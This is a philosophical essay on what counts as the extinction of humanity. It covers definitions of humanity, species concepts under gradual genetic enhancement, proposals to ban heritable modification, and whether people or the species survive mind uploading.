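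Frick's theory gives less reason to think that human bodies matter. He says humanity is special for its language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history, all of which the AI heirs could have.

Finneron-Burns takes an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay "The Human Prejudice" distinguishes objective from subjective value. It may matter to us that humans rather than robots write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. Williams also imagines well-meaning aliens who decide that the universe would be better without us, and he suggests that we could ask a human who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on.

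Finneron-Burns concludes that we should define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The table shows whether humanity still exists under her definition, the dictionary's and the three broad ones.

| Case | All living humans | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Ord | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Mass uploading | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
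| AI heirs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misaligned AI | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Last Man Standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Stupid Virus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under all five definitions, humanity is gone after Asteroid and Childless, and it survives in Coexistence as long as the remaining humans flourish. The entries for AI heirs are based on the assumptions that the machines can tell right from wrong and that "descendants" can include things we build. Greaves and MacAskill include *Homo sapiens* by name, so the victims of the virus still count as human under their definition. They also remain part of humanity under Ord's definition, even though he singled out humans for their ability to respond to moral reasons, which the victims have lost.

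It is unclear how Finneron-Burns would classify gradual enhancement. She uses "humans" to mean members of *Homo sapiens*, which excludes any new species that enhancement produces. But she also says that most risk scholars would see nothing particularly bad in our evolving into another species of the genus *Homo*, and takes this as a sign that people don't really care about preserving the species itself. If she is right, "human bodies" should probably include the bodies of our altered descendants.

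### Why should bodies matter?

One argument that bodies matter appeals to the worth of being human. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* argues that humanness is a moral quality beyond happiness. Its example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs keep everyone happy but nobody has human relationships or a human way of life. This is a good example against people who value only happiness, but Huxley's characters have human bodies, and uploads might have what they lack. The example therefore supports the part of Finneron-Burns's definition that requires culture and flourishing, but not the part about bodies.

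A better defense starts from a view that Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, associates with Frick and G. A. Cohen. On this view, we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, and humanity is one of them. A father may love his daughter because she is funny and kind, but he loves her in particular and would not swap her for a funnier, kinder girl. Similarly, reason and art may explain why humanity is worth preserving, but we want to preserve the humanity that already exists, and it exists in human bodies. So we don't need to show that bodies have value apart from what humans can do with them.

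This seems to be the best answer to the demand for an explanation, and it shows why someone might object to AI heirs even if they were better than us at everything. But it establishes less than Finneron-Burns wants, because we still have to decide which existing thing we are conserving. If it is a biological population, bodies are essential. If it is a long conversation among people who teach, argue and remember one another, it might continue in machines, as an orchestra continues after its original players have retired. A person who cares mainly about the conversation could accept the whole argument and still regard Mass uploading as survival.

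### Is the definition favoritism?

Finneron-Burns would exclude a conscious machine from humanity even if it could think, love and suffer exactly as we do. A future historian might see this exclusion as another example of a mistake that Sebo (2022) describes in *Moral Circle Explosion*. According to Sebo, Western philosophers began with a narrow moral circle because they overestimated what it takes to matter morally and underestimated how many beings qualify, and the circle has gradually expanded since.

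But we can deny that something is human without denying that it matters. Dogs aren't human, and it is still wrong to torture them. Sebo himself mentions the possibility that we have different duties to those with whom we have particular relationships than to everyone else. A mother who saves her own child first need not think that other children matter less. Kinship with our species could work the same way. Williams's prejudice would then be a kind of loyalty, compatible with treating machines decently.

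Some philosophers give loyalty a central place. Handfield argues that our most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to ultimately favor a faster end. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler expects people facing the end of humanity to lose many of their attachments, and concludes that in this respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. If either is right, we could not remove the partiality from our concern for humanity without losing much of the concern. But attachments vary, and someone who talks every week to her uploaded grandmother may feel closer to her than to any stranger with a body. Williams's distinction gives us no reason to correct her.

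Loyalty can justify a definition that leaves machines out of humanity. But Finneron-Burns also says that "it is no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humans to go extinct, and this claim needs more support. In Childless and AI heirs, the humans live the same lives and die out in the same way, but in AI heirs the world afterwards contains conscious beings whose lives go well. She could defend her claim by holding that creating happy beings never makes the world better. That is a respectable position, and it would apply to happy human babies as much as to machines. If instead she gives the machines' happiness no weight because they are machines, she is making the mistake that Sebo describes, because good lives of another kind are still worth something even though human lives matter more *to us*.

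### Can a living population be extinct?

Hell on Earth might contain eight billion people, so it seems odd to call humanity extinct there. It seems odder still if these people later overthrow their government and begin to flourish, because humanity would then have come back from extinction even though people had been alive the whole time. Flourishing also comes in degrees. Many people in the past lived with constant hunger and disease, and we don't usually say that humanity didn't exist then.

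Finneron-Burns can answer that human extinction and the extinction of humanity are different events. Only the second happens in Hell on Earth, so her definition doesn't imply that the sufferers aren't human beings or that we may ignore them. She would be using "humanity" for something that can be lost and regained, as when we say that a brutal prison robs people of their humanity. Her definition would then sound odd because we usually use "extinction" for the loss of a species.

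But Finneron-Burns describes a simpler solution when she discusses Frick. She asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or part of what gives it value. If flourishing only gives it value, then humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost much of what made it worth preserving. Frick's wording fits this reading, since he says we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes rather than that it "grimly soldiers on", and something that soldiers on must still exist.

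We can say how terrible an outcome is without calling it extinction. Bostrom counts a future in which a small population barely survives in misery as an existential catastrophe, and Ord has separate categories for collapse and dystopia. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, likewise distinguishes extinction from irrecoverable collapse and dystopia. The distinction is useful because people in a dystopia might still escape, perhaps with help, even if the odds are terrible.

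Her other two cases are more convincing. Conservation biologists call a species functionally extinct when a few members are alive but the population can't recover. Last Man Standing fits that description, though it would still be wrong to harm the survivors. In The Stupid Virus, people have lost the ability to reason, and with it language, science and the capacity to take responsibility for their actions. Reason is more plausibly part of what humanity is than happiness is. So Finneron-Burns could drop flourishing and define humanity as a viable population of human beings who can reason and share a culture. That would preserve her verdicts about the virus, the last couple, the uploads and the AI heirs, but humanity would count as surviving in Hell on Earth, although in horrible conditions.

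## Enhancement: can a species end without anyone dying out?

In the Hell on Earth scenario, the world is full of people, but Finneron-Burns says that humanity is gone. Gradual enhancement poses nearly the reverse problem. Nobody dies early, but by the end no members of *Homo sapiens* are left, and it is hard to say who or what has died out.

### Changing without branching

Biologists distinguish two ways for a new species to arise. In *cladogenesis*, a population splits, and the branches diverge until they are separate species. In *anagenesis*, the whole population changes, without splitting, until biologists give it a new name. The old species has then undergone phyletic extinction.

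When one species turns into another, some biologists call the end of the earlier species pseudoextinction, because its line of descent continues. The dodo, by contrast, left no descendants. In a pseudoextinction, parents keep having children, and a taxonomist later draws a boundary somewhere among the fossils. Counting such boundaries as extinctions would overstate how many lineages died out.

Fossils don't always show which process took place. Many researchers thought that *Australopithecus anamensis*, an early relative of ours, had turned entirely into *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the famous skeleton Lucy. In 2019, researchers described a skull suggesting that the two overlapped for about 100,000 years. If they did, the line must have branched, since a species can't live alongside the one it has entirely turned into.

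Genetic enhancement could produce a new species much faster than natural selection would. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) describes how parents could have the genes of sperm, eggs or early embryos edited, and how their children would pass the changes on. Small changes would add up over the generations, and more radical ones might include genes from other animals. Eventually our descendants might be unable to have viable offspring with people like us, and Rueda treats this as a point at which humans and posthumans diverge.

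### Three kinds of species concept

Whether these descendants would be a new species depends on how we define a species. Biologists have more than twenty definitions, of which three kinds matter most here.

- *Biological*: a species is a population whose members can interbreed with one another but not with members of other populations.
- *Phylogenetic*: a species is a section of the tree of life. On the strictest version, it begins when its line branches off and ends when the line branches again or dies out.
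- *Essentialist*: a species consists of all and only the organisms that share some essential property.

On the biological concept, Gradual enhancement ends with a new species, because the descendants in this case, by stipulation, could not interbreed with us. But biologists designed this concept for populations alive at the same time. To apply it to people who live centuries apart, we have to ask whether they could interbreed if they met, or if someone thawed sperm from our time.

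The strict phylogenetic concept gives the opposite answer. Every family in Gradual enhancement takes part, so the population never branches, and the descendants are still *Homo sapiens* however strange they become. A looser version counts any population with a distinctive inherited trait as a species. Once every child carried one such edit, there would be a new species, and humanity might go through several in a few centuries. (When taxonomists adopted a phylogenetic concept for one set of amphibians, 15 species became 140.)

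On an essentialist concept, whether enhancement ends our species depends on which traits are essential to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists have struggled to find traits that occur in all and only the members of a species, and evolutionary theory explains why. We could still choose an essence, such as a particular set of genes. That would give the end of *Homo sapiens* an exact date, but it would also mean that some mother belonged to our species and her baby did not, even though only a single genetic edit separated them.

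So calling Gradual enhancement a terminal extinction relies on something like the biological species concept. A strict cladist, who defines species by branching, could accept the same facts about who was born and deny that any species had ended.

### Oderberg's rational animals

Oderberg (2014), an essentialist, denies in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* that enhancement could ever produce a species superior to ours. He classifies organisms by their form, which includes their appearance, structure and characteristic functions. He thinks that genes matter to classification only because of what they do, and that ancestry doesn't matter at all. He points out that chemists classify hydrogen by its structure and behavior, even though we could trace it back to the first minutes after the Big Bang.

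Oderberg takes his account of the human form from Aristotle, who held that a human being is a rational animal. He imagines Glog, a creature with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a body of clay, which feeds on helium and talks in microwave pulses. Glog can reason, has a plan for its life and wonders about its own mortality. We could in principle talk to it with the right equipment. Oderberg concludes that Glog is human, and that it differs from *Homo sapiens* only as one variety of a species differs from another.

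If Glog is human, an enhanced descendant of ours surely is too. Oderberg also argues more generally that differences of degree never create a new species. A mastiff is much stronger than a poodle, but both are dogs. A superhuman would surpass us by having more of what we already have, such as better reasoning or a stronger and longer-lived body, so it would still be a rational animal, and therefore human. A being both superior to us and different in kind would have to be a bodiless spirit, like an angel, or God, who knows everything without having to reason, and no engineer could turn us into either.

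The weak point is the assumption that every improvement must be more of something we already have. Before any animal could reason, a complete list of animal abilities would have included perception and movement but not reason. Someone working from that list might have wrongly concluded that a superior animal could only see better or run faster. Posthumans might likewise have an ability that differs from reasoning as much as reasoning differs from sight. We can't describe such an ability, but that doesn't show it is impossible.

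Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little to people who want *Homo sapiens* to survive. Oderberg counts *Homo sapiens* as one variety of rational animal, so the variety could disappear while humans in his sense lived on. Those humans need not even be related to us. If rational animals live on some distant planet, by Oderberg's definition humans would survive an asteroid that killed everyone on Earth, which would not reassure most people who fear extinction.

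### The end of a species in 35 generations

A hypothetical example shows how a species could end under the biological concept. Suppose each generation is 2% less fertile with today's humans than the one before, where fertility is the chance that a couple can have healthy, fertile children, relative to a couple from the same generation. After n generations, fertility with today's humans is 0.98^n. If biologists draw the species line at one half, *Homo sapiens* ends at generation 35, when fertility falls from just over 0.50 to about 0.49. At 25 years per generation, that takes 875 years.

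Members of generation 35 differ from their parents no more than their parents differed from their grandparents, and they could have children with members of generation 34 at 98% of the normal rate. *Homo sapiens* would have ended at generation 6 if biologists had drawn the line at 90%, and at generation 114 if they had drawn it at 10%. Those dates are 2,700 years apart, but the choice between them changes nothing about anyone's life.

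We also get a contradiction if we apply the rule to every pair of generations. Generation 34 is the same species as us, and generation 35 is the same species as generation 34, but generation 35 is not the same species as us.

Living animals already show this pattern in *ring species*, such as the *Ensatina* salamanders of California and the greenish warblers of the Himalayas, which Oderberg mentions. Neighboring populations interbreed all along the chain, but those at the two ends do not. If the whole chain counts as one species, it seems that a chain of generations should too, and generation 100 would still be *Homo sapiens*. But the same reasoning would put us in the same species as the fish we descend from, because every one of our ancestors belonged to the same species as its parents. We have to draw a line somewhere, and its exact place is a matter of convention.

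A species' ending can be real even if it has no exact date. Latin turned into Italian and Spanish gradually enough that every generation of parents could understand their children, yet nobody grows up speaking Latin today.

More importantly, extinction through enhancement has no victim. People usually dread extinction because it kills people or leaves no one to come after us, and enhancement does neither. Something might still be lost if our descendants stopped feeling grief or lost interest in music. But they could lose these things by generation 10, while they were still *Homo sapiens*, or keep them for a thousand generations. We can't predict which will happen from where one species ends and the next begins.

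Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is can object to the change as a whole, just as we can regret the erosion of a coastline without naming the day it was ruined. But gradual enhancement is extinction only in the sense that our descendants would be classified as a different species, and that alone gives us no reason to mourn.

### A duty to make way?

So far nobody has been trying to end the species. Rueda constructs an argument that we ought to try, and then rejects it.

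Rueda starts from Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Most people want humanity to go on having descendants, so Rueda applies the principle to humanity as a whole. If posthumans would live better than humans, our descendants should be posthumans. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than ours.

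Human extinction becomes relevant once we add a strictly impartial utilitarianism, which counts well-being equally whichever species enjoys it. Rueda supposes that an average posthuman life contains twice as much well-being as a human one, so a posthuman future could be much better than a human one even with a smaller population. For someone who accepts all this, giving way to posthumans would be a duty, not just a noble sacrifice.

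A preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences, could reply that posthumans don't exist and so have no preferences to satisfy. Rueda therefore bases the principle on an older form of utilitarianism, described by the philosopher R. M. Hare, which gives weight to possible happy people's interest in existing.

The step to extinction also requires that humans and posthumans compete for the same places. If the Earth can support ten billion people of either kind, replacing every human with a posthuman doubles the total well-being. But if the posthumans moved to other planets and had no use for the Earth, ten billion humans with good lives would add to the total, and a utilitarian would have no reason to want them gone.

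Rueda raises three objections of his own. One, the *replacement problem*, is that humanity would not change all at once. Many people would refuse to be enhanced, and enhancement might create new hierarchies or violent conflict between humans and posthumans. These harms matter even if the final state is wonderful. A defender of the principle could accept a world with both humans and posthumans, but Rueda answers that the principle's goal is complete replacement.

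His second objection concerns *intergenerational justice*. The generations before posthumanity would have to fund the research and live through the social upheaval, and would have less to spend on poverty and climate change. Laboratory animals would suffer too. Defenders can reply that posthuman bliss might be great enough to outweigh these harms, and that the earlier generations would enjoy some enhancements themselves. But posthumanity may never arrive. An asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project after those sacrifices, before anyone received the main benefit.

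Rueda calls the third objection the *alignment problem*, a possible mismatch between our values and those of posthumans. We might give them long lives and powerful intellects and find that they care about something else. Bostrom has argued that we can justify posthuman capacities by values we already hold, such as health and intelligence. Rueda replies that transhumanists themselves say we can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari similarly argues against Bostrom that if we can't understand what posthuman lives would be like, their supposed goodness can't give us a reason to create them.

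This argument works well against a plan to create remote and incomprehensible beings, but much less well against the steps that lead to generation 35. A couple who edit an embryo to prevent dementia know why their daughter will be glad of it, and she will know as much about her own children.

Rueda's objections concern the harms of becoming posthuman, who would bear them and whether we would get what we wanted. None of them implies that it would be bad for *Homo sapiens* to disappear. He also admits that if we reject radical enhancement but allow moderate enhancement, the moderate changes might still add up to a new species. People who favor enhancement but don't want posthumans could say that they foresee this result but don't intend it. Rueda thinks longtermists can't dismiss the result so easily, because they hold that the remote consequences of our actions matter.

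### A treaty to preserve the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed stopping the process at the start. Their draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species" would require countries to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with an intentionally modified embryo or a clone.

They object partly on safety grounds, because the first attempts would be dangerous experiments on women and children. They also argue that human rights depend on our common humanity, so changing what a human is threatens the foundation of those rights. They call cloning and heritable modification crimes against humanity "of a unique sort". In their view, no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans, and only a body that represents everyone on the planet should make such a decision.

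They also predict violence. Posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans might attack first in self-defense. Because of this potential for genocide, they describe species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They dismiss the hope of equal access to enhancement, since they estimate that fewer than one person in ten had access to contemporary medical care.

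Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species. He expects a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unmodified. He also points out that laws already protect people of very unequal strength and intelligence from one another. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and kill the shortest 10%, but they don't.

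Bostrom distinguishes between dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, and dignity as excellence of character. He argues that posthumans could have both, and that granting them moral status would not reduce ours, since Western societies have extended full status to women and to people of other races without taking it from anyone else. In his view, dignity depends on what we are and can become, not on our pedigree. A hunter-gatherer might already regard us as posthuman because of our cities, telephones and long lives, yet we don't think these have taken away our dignity.

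Bostrom is right that moral status doesn't depend on species. If rights required membership in *Homo sapiens*, the members of generation 35 would be born without them because of a line that biologists could have drawn elsewhere. But Annas and colleagues also fear that people will deny rights to those who seem different, even if they shouldn't, and the example of tall people doesn't address that fear. Tall people don't think of themselves as a group, and they have short children and friends. Enhanced people might live in separate neighborhoods, attend separate schools and marry among themselves.

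The proposed ban also covers procedures that have nothing to do with creating a new species. *Heritable human genome editing* gives the example of replacing a defective gene that causes spinal muscular atrophy. Doing this in sperm before fertilization would give a child a working version of a gene that most people already have, and the convention would make it a crime. The ban also covers cloning, although a clone has the genome of an existing human. Annas and colleagues oppose cloning partly because they expect it to lead to attempts at "better" children, so their argument depends on a slippery slope.

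Governments did not adopt anything so broad. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, already barred interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. In November 2003 a committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The same committee later backed a declaration against human cloning, but it was not legally binding, McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

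### Choice, pressure and policy

Every family takes part in Gradual enhancement, but the case doesn't specify whether they do so by free choice, under social pressure or because a government makes them.

Suppose first that each couple edits their child's genes purely for the child's sake. Nobody chooses to end the species, just as no Roman chose to end Latin. Bostrom wants parents to have broad freedom over reproduction and adults over their own bodies, and he cites the coercive eugenics of the last century as a warning against letting governments decide.

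Children don't choose their genes. Hans Jonas feared that technology would give the living power over later generations, who would be defenseless against it. Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do and could reverse whatever they disliked. He adds that if parents don't choose a child's genes, chance determines them. The first reply is weaker than the second, because an edit might shape a person's desires so thoroughly that she would never want to reverse it. Her approval would then be weak evidence in the edit's favor.

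Social pressure makes the parents' choice less free too. Annas and colleagues discuss the biologist Lee Silver, who expects enhancement to become unstoppable because parents will want a competitive advantage for their children and the market will provide it. Suppose an edit improves exam results but slightly raises the risk of depression. The first children who have it win the best university places. Once nearly everyone has it, nobody gains an advantage, but a couple who refuse it will put their child at the bottom of the class. Every couple might prefer a world without the edit and buy it anyway. Freedom from government interference doesn't help them, and they might welcome a law against that particular edit, which would be far narrower than a ban on all heritable changes.

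The Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, by contrast, calls for a species-wide policy aimed at the end of *Homo sapiens*. A parent who is forced to have an enhanced child has been wronged even though nobody has died. But the treaty is also a species-wide policy. It would override parents who want to spare their children a disease, and a United Nations vote would not by itself make that fair to them. A vote could just as easily require everyone to be enhanced.

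Free choice, pressure and government policy could all produce the same descendants in the same number of generations. Someone who accepts the free choice but objects to the government policy is therefore objecting to coercion, and would have the same objection if the policy kept us within *Homo sapiens*.

### When some people stay unmodified

If half the population refuses every edit, the lineage splits, and the species boundary separates people who are alive at the same time. In generation 35, a modified man and an unmodified woman have about half the usual chance of having children together. The populations could separate much earlier if families disapproved of such marriages. The Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2007) lists mate choice and hybrid sterility among the factors that stop genes from flowing between species.

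Whether there would be two species or Bostrom's continuum depends on the people in between. Members of a family that stopped after 17 generations of edits would have about 71% of normal fertility with unmodified people and about 70% with generation 35. As long as enough such families existed, genes could pass from one end of the population to the other, as they do in a ring species of salamander. But if companies sold enhancement only as one expensive package, there might be no such families, and the result would be close to the split Silver predicted between the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

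On the biological concept, *Homo sapiens* survives this split as long as a viable population of unmodified people remains. By the highest estimate given earlier, a viable population is 40,000 people, or 0.0005% of today's population. If a single community of that size remained unmodified, there would be no terminal extinction, even if nearly everyone else's descendants had changed exactly as they do in Gradual enhancement. We can therefore infer very little from the species' survival about what has happened to most of its members' families.

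Under the strict phylogenetic species concept, the split itself ends *Homo sapiens*, because a species stops existing when its line branches. The unmodified people would belong to a new species even if they were exactly like us. This is a good reason not to use that concept when we ask whether humanity has survived.

A split also makes conflict possible. Annas and colleagues expect slaughter because the two groups would be separate species, while Oderberg expects a bitter struggle because they would be the same species. He compares it to a civil war, which he thinks is usually nastier than a war against outsiders. Both mechanisms are plausible, and people have committed genocide against their own species. So we can't predict how the two groups would treat each other from whether they are one species or two. Their wealth, their laws and whether they still marry each other are likely to matter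 more.

Whatever the cause, the unmodified population might eventually dwindle to nothing. *Homo sapiens* would then have a last member, who died on a particular day, whereas there is no such person in gradual enhancement.

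## Mind uploading: survival of persons and survival of the species

Mass uploading would also give *Homo sapiens* a last member, the last person to be scanned. It is hard to say whether that person dies. The scanner takes their brain apart, and then something in a computer wakes up with their memories. If it is the same person, they are alive but no longer a biological human. Otherwise, they died in the scanner, as did everyone scanned before them.

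Whether individual people survive and whether humanity survives are separate questions. Everyone alive today will almost certainly be dead in 130 years, but humanity may still be thriving because people keep having children. Uploading might instead keep every person alive but leave no *Homo sapiens*. That is possible only if a person can stop being a member of the species without ceasing to exist, just as people stop being teenagers without ceasing to exist.

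### How uploading might work

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three procedures.

- *Destructive uploading*: technicians freeze a brain and analyze it layer by layer. They record the neurons and their connections, and load the results into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave.
- *Gradual uploading*: tiny robots enter a living brain, and each attaches itself to a neuron. Once a robot can imitate its neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside. This continues until no neurons are left.
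- *Nondestructive uploading*: a scanner records the brain in enough detail to emulate it and leaves it unharmed.

All three kinds of uploading require that a computer can simulate everything neurons do. Chalmers did not expect a nondestructive scanner in the near future. If everyone used one, eight billion humans would go on living alongside eight billion emulations. This would be a version of Coexistence, and the human species would not have gone extinct.

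The uploads in Mass uploading are conscious by stipulation, but being conscious doesn't make them the same people who were scanned. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has all the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

### Torres's argument from copies

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that nobody could move into a computer:

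1. An uploaded mind can have duplicates, because anyone can copy the program.
2. A self can't have duplicates. If there were two of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. If one were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once.
3. So an uploaded mind is not you.

Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls pressing the upload button a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

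The word "duplicate" is ambiguous here. A museum could make a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone, and there would still be only one Rosetta Stone. In that sense, a self can also have a duplicate, someone else exactly like you. Torres is right that one self can't become two and remain one, but neither can one uploaded mind. Copying the program might just produce a second upload who isn't you and leave the first unchanged.

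The philosopher Eric Olson gives a version that avoids this problem in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. Suppose technicians load a single scan into two computers at the same moment. The two uploads have exactly the same history, so we can't tell them apart by history as we could the real Rosetta Stone and its replica. If either upload is you, both are. But they can't both be you, because they are two and you are one, so neither is. And if loading the scan into two computers doesn't move you into either, it is hard to see how loading it into only one could move you there.

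Some people would say that one thing can be in two places at once. *Moby-Dick* is now in both France and China, and the novel survives if a copy burns. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object like this, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has similarly suggested that he is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time". Olson replies that patterns don't do anything. If we move a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change, but the square pattern doesn't turn into a circular one. People fall asleep, wake up and change their minds, so a person can't literally be a pattern.

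Others say that you survive as long as only one upload continues your mental life. Olson finds this arbitrary, because switching on a second computer would destroy you even if it were in another building and had no effect on the first. The rule seems even less plausible when the scan is nondestructive. The upload and the original human would both continue your mental life, so you would cease to exist. Martians with a good enough scanner could end your existence mid-sentence by scanning and uploading you, and neither the person who finished the sentence nor anyone else would notice.

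Olson also describes a stranger solution. Perhaps two people sat in your chair all along and shared a single life until the scan, like two railway lines that share a track before they diverge. One of them is now in France and the other in China, so nobody is in two places. But on this view, we can't tell how many people are in a room until we know what will happen to them.

The copies therefore mean that anyone who believes we can survive uploading must accept something odd about persons. But other theories of what we are also have odd consequences, so this doesn't show that uploading is death.

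### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit thought that we worry too much about which upload, if any, is you. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, sets out his reasoning for uploads. Parfit himself used a case in which surgeons transplant the two halves of one brain into two bodies. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A single upload, on Computer 1, would be as good for you as ordinary survival.
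2. Adding an upload on Computer 2 can't take away whatever was good about the one on Computer 1.
3. So the double upload is also about as good for you as ordinary survival.
4. But in the double upload, neither upload is you.
5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

On Parfit's view, what matters is psychological continuity, the chains of memory, intention and character that link you to someone in the future. If he is right, Torres's conclusion may be true without giving anyone a reason to refuse to be scanned.

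However, Torres can reject the first premise. Someone who thinks a single upload is a stranger with your memories will think the same of two. Parfit's argument removes the objection about copies, but it doesn't show that uploading is a good idea.

Weir raises a further difficulty for transhumanists, who want to upload to avoid death because they think it is terrible. Parfit thought that continuity deserves only modest concern, much less than we usually have for our own survival. If he is right, uploading may preserve everything that matters, but what it preserves matters less than transhumanists supposed. Their hope makes more sense if personal identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, perhaps about an indivisible soul. But then we have no reason to think that copying a brain would transfer the soul.

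Olson doubts that uploading preserves even what matters. He imagines kidnappers who scan him without harming him, create an upload, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. If the upload had everything he cares about in his own future, he should be indifferent. But even if he were completely selfish, he would much rather they tortured the upload.

Most of us would choose as Olson does. But the upload would remember making that choice and would think it a terrible mistake. The choice also depends on there being a human left to protect, and in Mass uploading there isn't one. Olson is not very confident about what his reaction proves.

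### Chalmers's gradual replacement

People might survive uploading if it happened slowly enough. Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, who has 1% of his brain replaced each month by silicon circuits that do the same job.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If a is b and b is c, then a is c.
3. So Dave(100), who has no neurons left, is Dave.

This resembles the chain of generations that was no longer *Homo sapiens* after 35 steps, but there we could draw the boundary wherever was convenient. We can't do that here because identity is transitive. If Dave is the same person after each operation as he was before it, he is the same person after all of them. Anyone who denies that Dave(100) is Dave has to say either that one of the monthly operations killed him or that survival comes in degrees.

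Chalmers finds both answers hard to accept. If Dave dies at a particular moment, then replacing his neurons one at a time would mean that a single neuron made the difference between life and death. If survival comes in degrees, Dave slowly dies over eight years while telling his wife that he feels fine. Parfit would have found the second answer easier to accept. He compared persons to nations, and it may be partly up to us whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. But most people facing an operation want to know whether they will wake up, and they would not be satisfied if told that this was up to them.

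Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. It is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once should be any different, and if it isn't, Dave survives destructive uploading too.

The best reply, according to Chalmers, is that the intermediate stages matter. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one by one, most of us would say it is still the same ship, but if they build a replica from scratch, they have made a new one. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo it, whereas he would happily choose the gradual kind. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, see no difference between the two for identity. Someone who is sure that slicing up a brain kills its owner could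 accept this and conclude that the tiny robots used in gradual uploading also kill him, but more slowly.

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were divided over whether a traveler would survive a teleporter that destroys him and builds a duplicate from new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that he survives, and 31% towards the view that he dies. The survey did not cover uploading.

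### Olson's animals

Olson thinks that puzzles about copies are only symptoms of a deeper problem:

1. We are material things, and apparently organisms.
2. A material thing can exchange its matter bit by bit, but it can't survive the loss of all its matter at once.
3. Uploading transfers information and no matter.
4. So uploading can't move any of us into a computer.

You can't send a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message. The animal you see in the mirror was once a microscopic embryo, which is not true of any computer.

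*Animalism* is the view that we are organisms. The usual argument for it starts from the human animal in your chair, which has a working brain and so is presumably thinking. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you would have trouble knowing which one you were. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson 2003) describes the view as deeply unpopular and lists Parfit among its opponents. Many people reject it because they think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would go with the brain and leave an organism behind.

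Animalism makes gradual uploading look less safe than Chalmers hopes. While the circuits are inside Dave's skull, an animalist could say that he is alive and has a very large prosthesis. But if his mental life moves to a computer elsewhere, the animal stays where it is. On this view Dave is that animal, so the technicians get rid of him when they dispose of the body.

### Four answers about Mass uploading

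We can use the identity arguments to determine whether the people survive, but to determine whether humanity survives, we also need a definition of humanity. These two questions have four possible combinations of answers.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| The people survive | Bostrom: people can migrate to computers, and humanity is intelligent life from Earth | Chalmers's tentative optimism, combined with Finneron-Burns's requirement of human bodies |
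| The people do not survive | Olson's animalism, combined with Greaves and MacAskill's definition | Torres: an upload is not the original, and humanity is *Homo sapiens* |

Bostrom and Torres each take a position on whether persons survive uploading and whether humanity does, though Bostrom's claim about migration depends on explicit assumptions about consciousness and identity. The other two positions each combine one philosopher's view of persons with the other's view of humanity, and both are consistent. For example, an animalist who counts uploads as human would say that everyone died on the day of the scans but humanity continued, as it does when a new generation replaces an old one, though much faster.

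Not all transhumanists belong in the top row. The investor Peter Thiel wants technology to transform the whole human body, but Torres quotes him as saying he would rather keep his body than have "just a computer program that simulates me". Gubrud describes a philosophy professor who said he "would love to be uploaded" but was about to explain to a transhumanist conference why uploading won't work.

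In Torres's terms, mass uploading is a terminal extinction but not a final one, whichever of the four positions is right. If the top row is right, eight billion people have exchanged their bodies for computers and nobody has died. If the bottom row is right, the scanners have killed as many people as the asteroid would have, and the copies falsely remember having been those people. Because the classification is the same in both cases, it leaves out whether the people who were uploaded survived, which almost everyone would want to know first.

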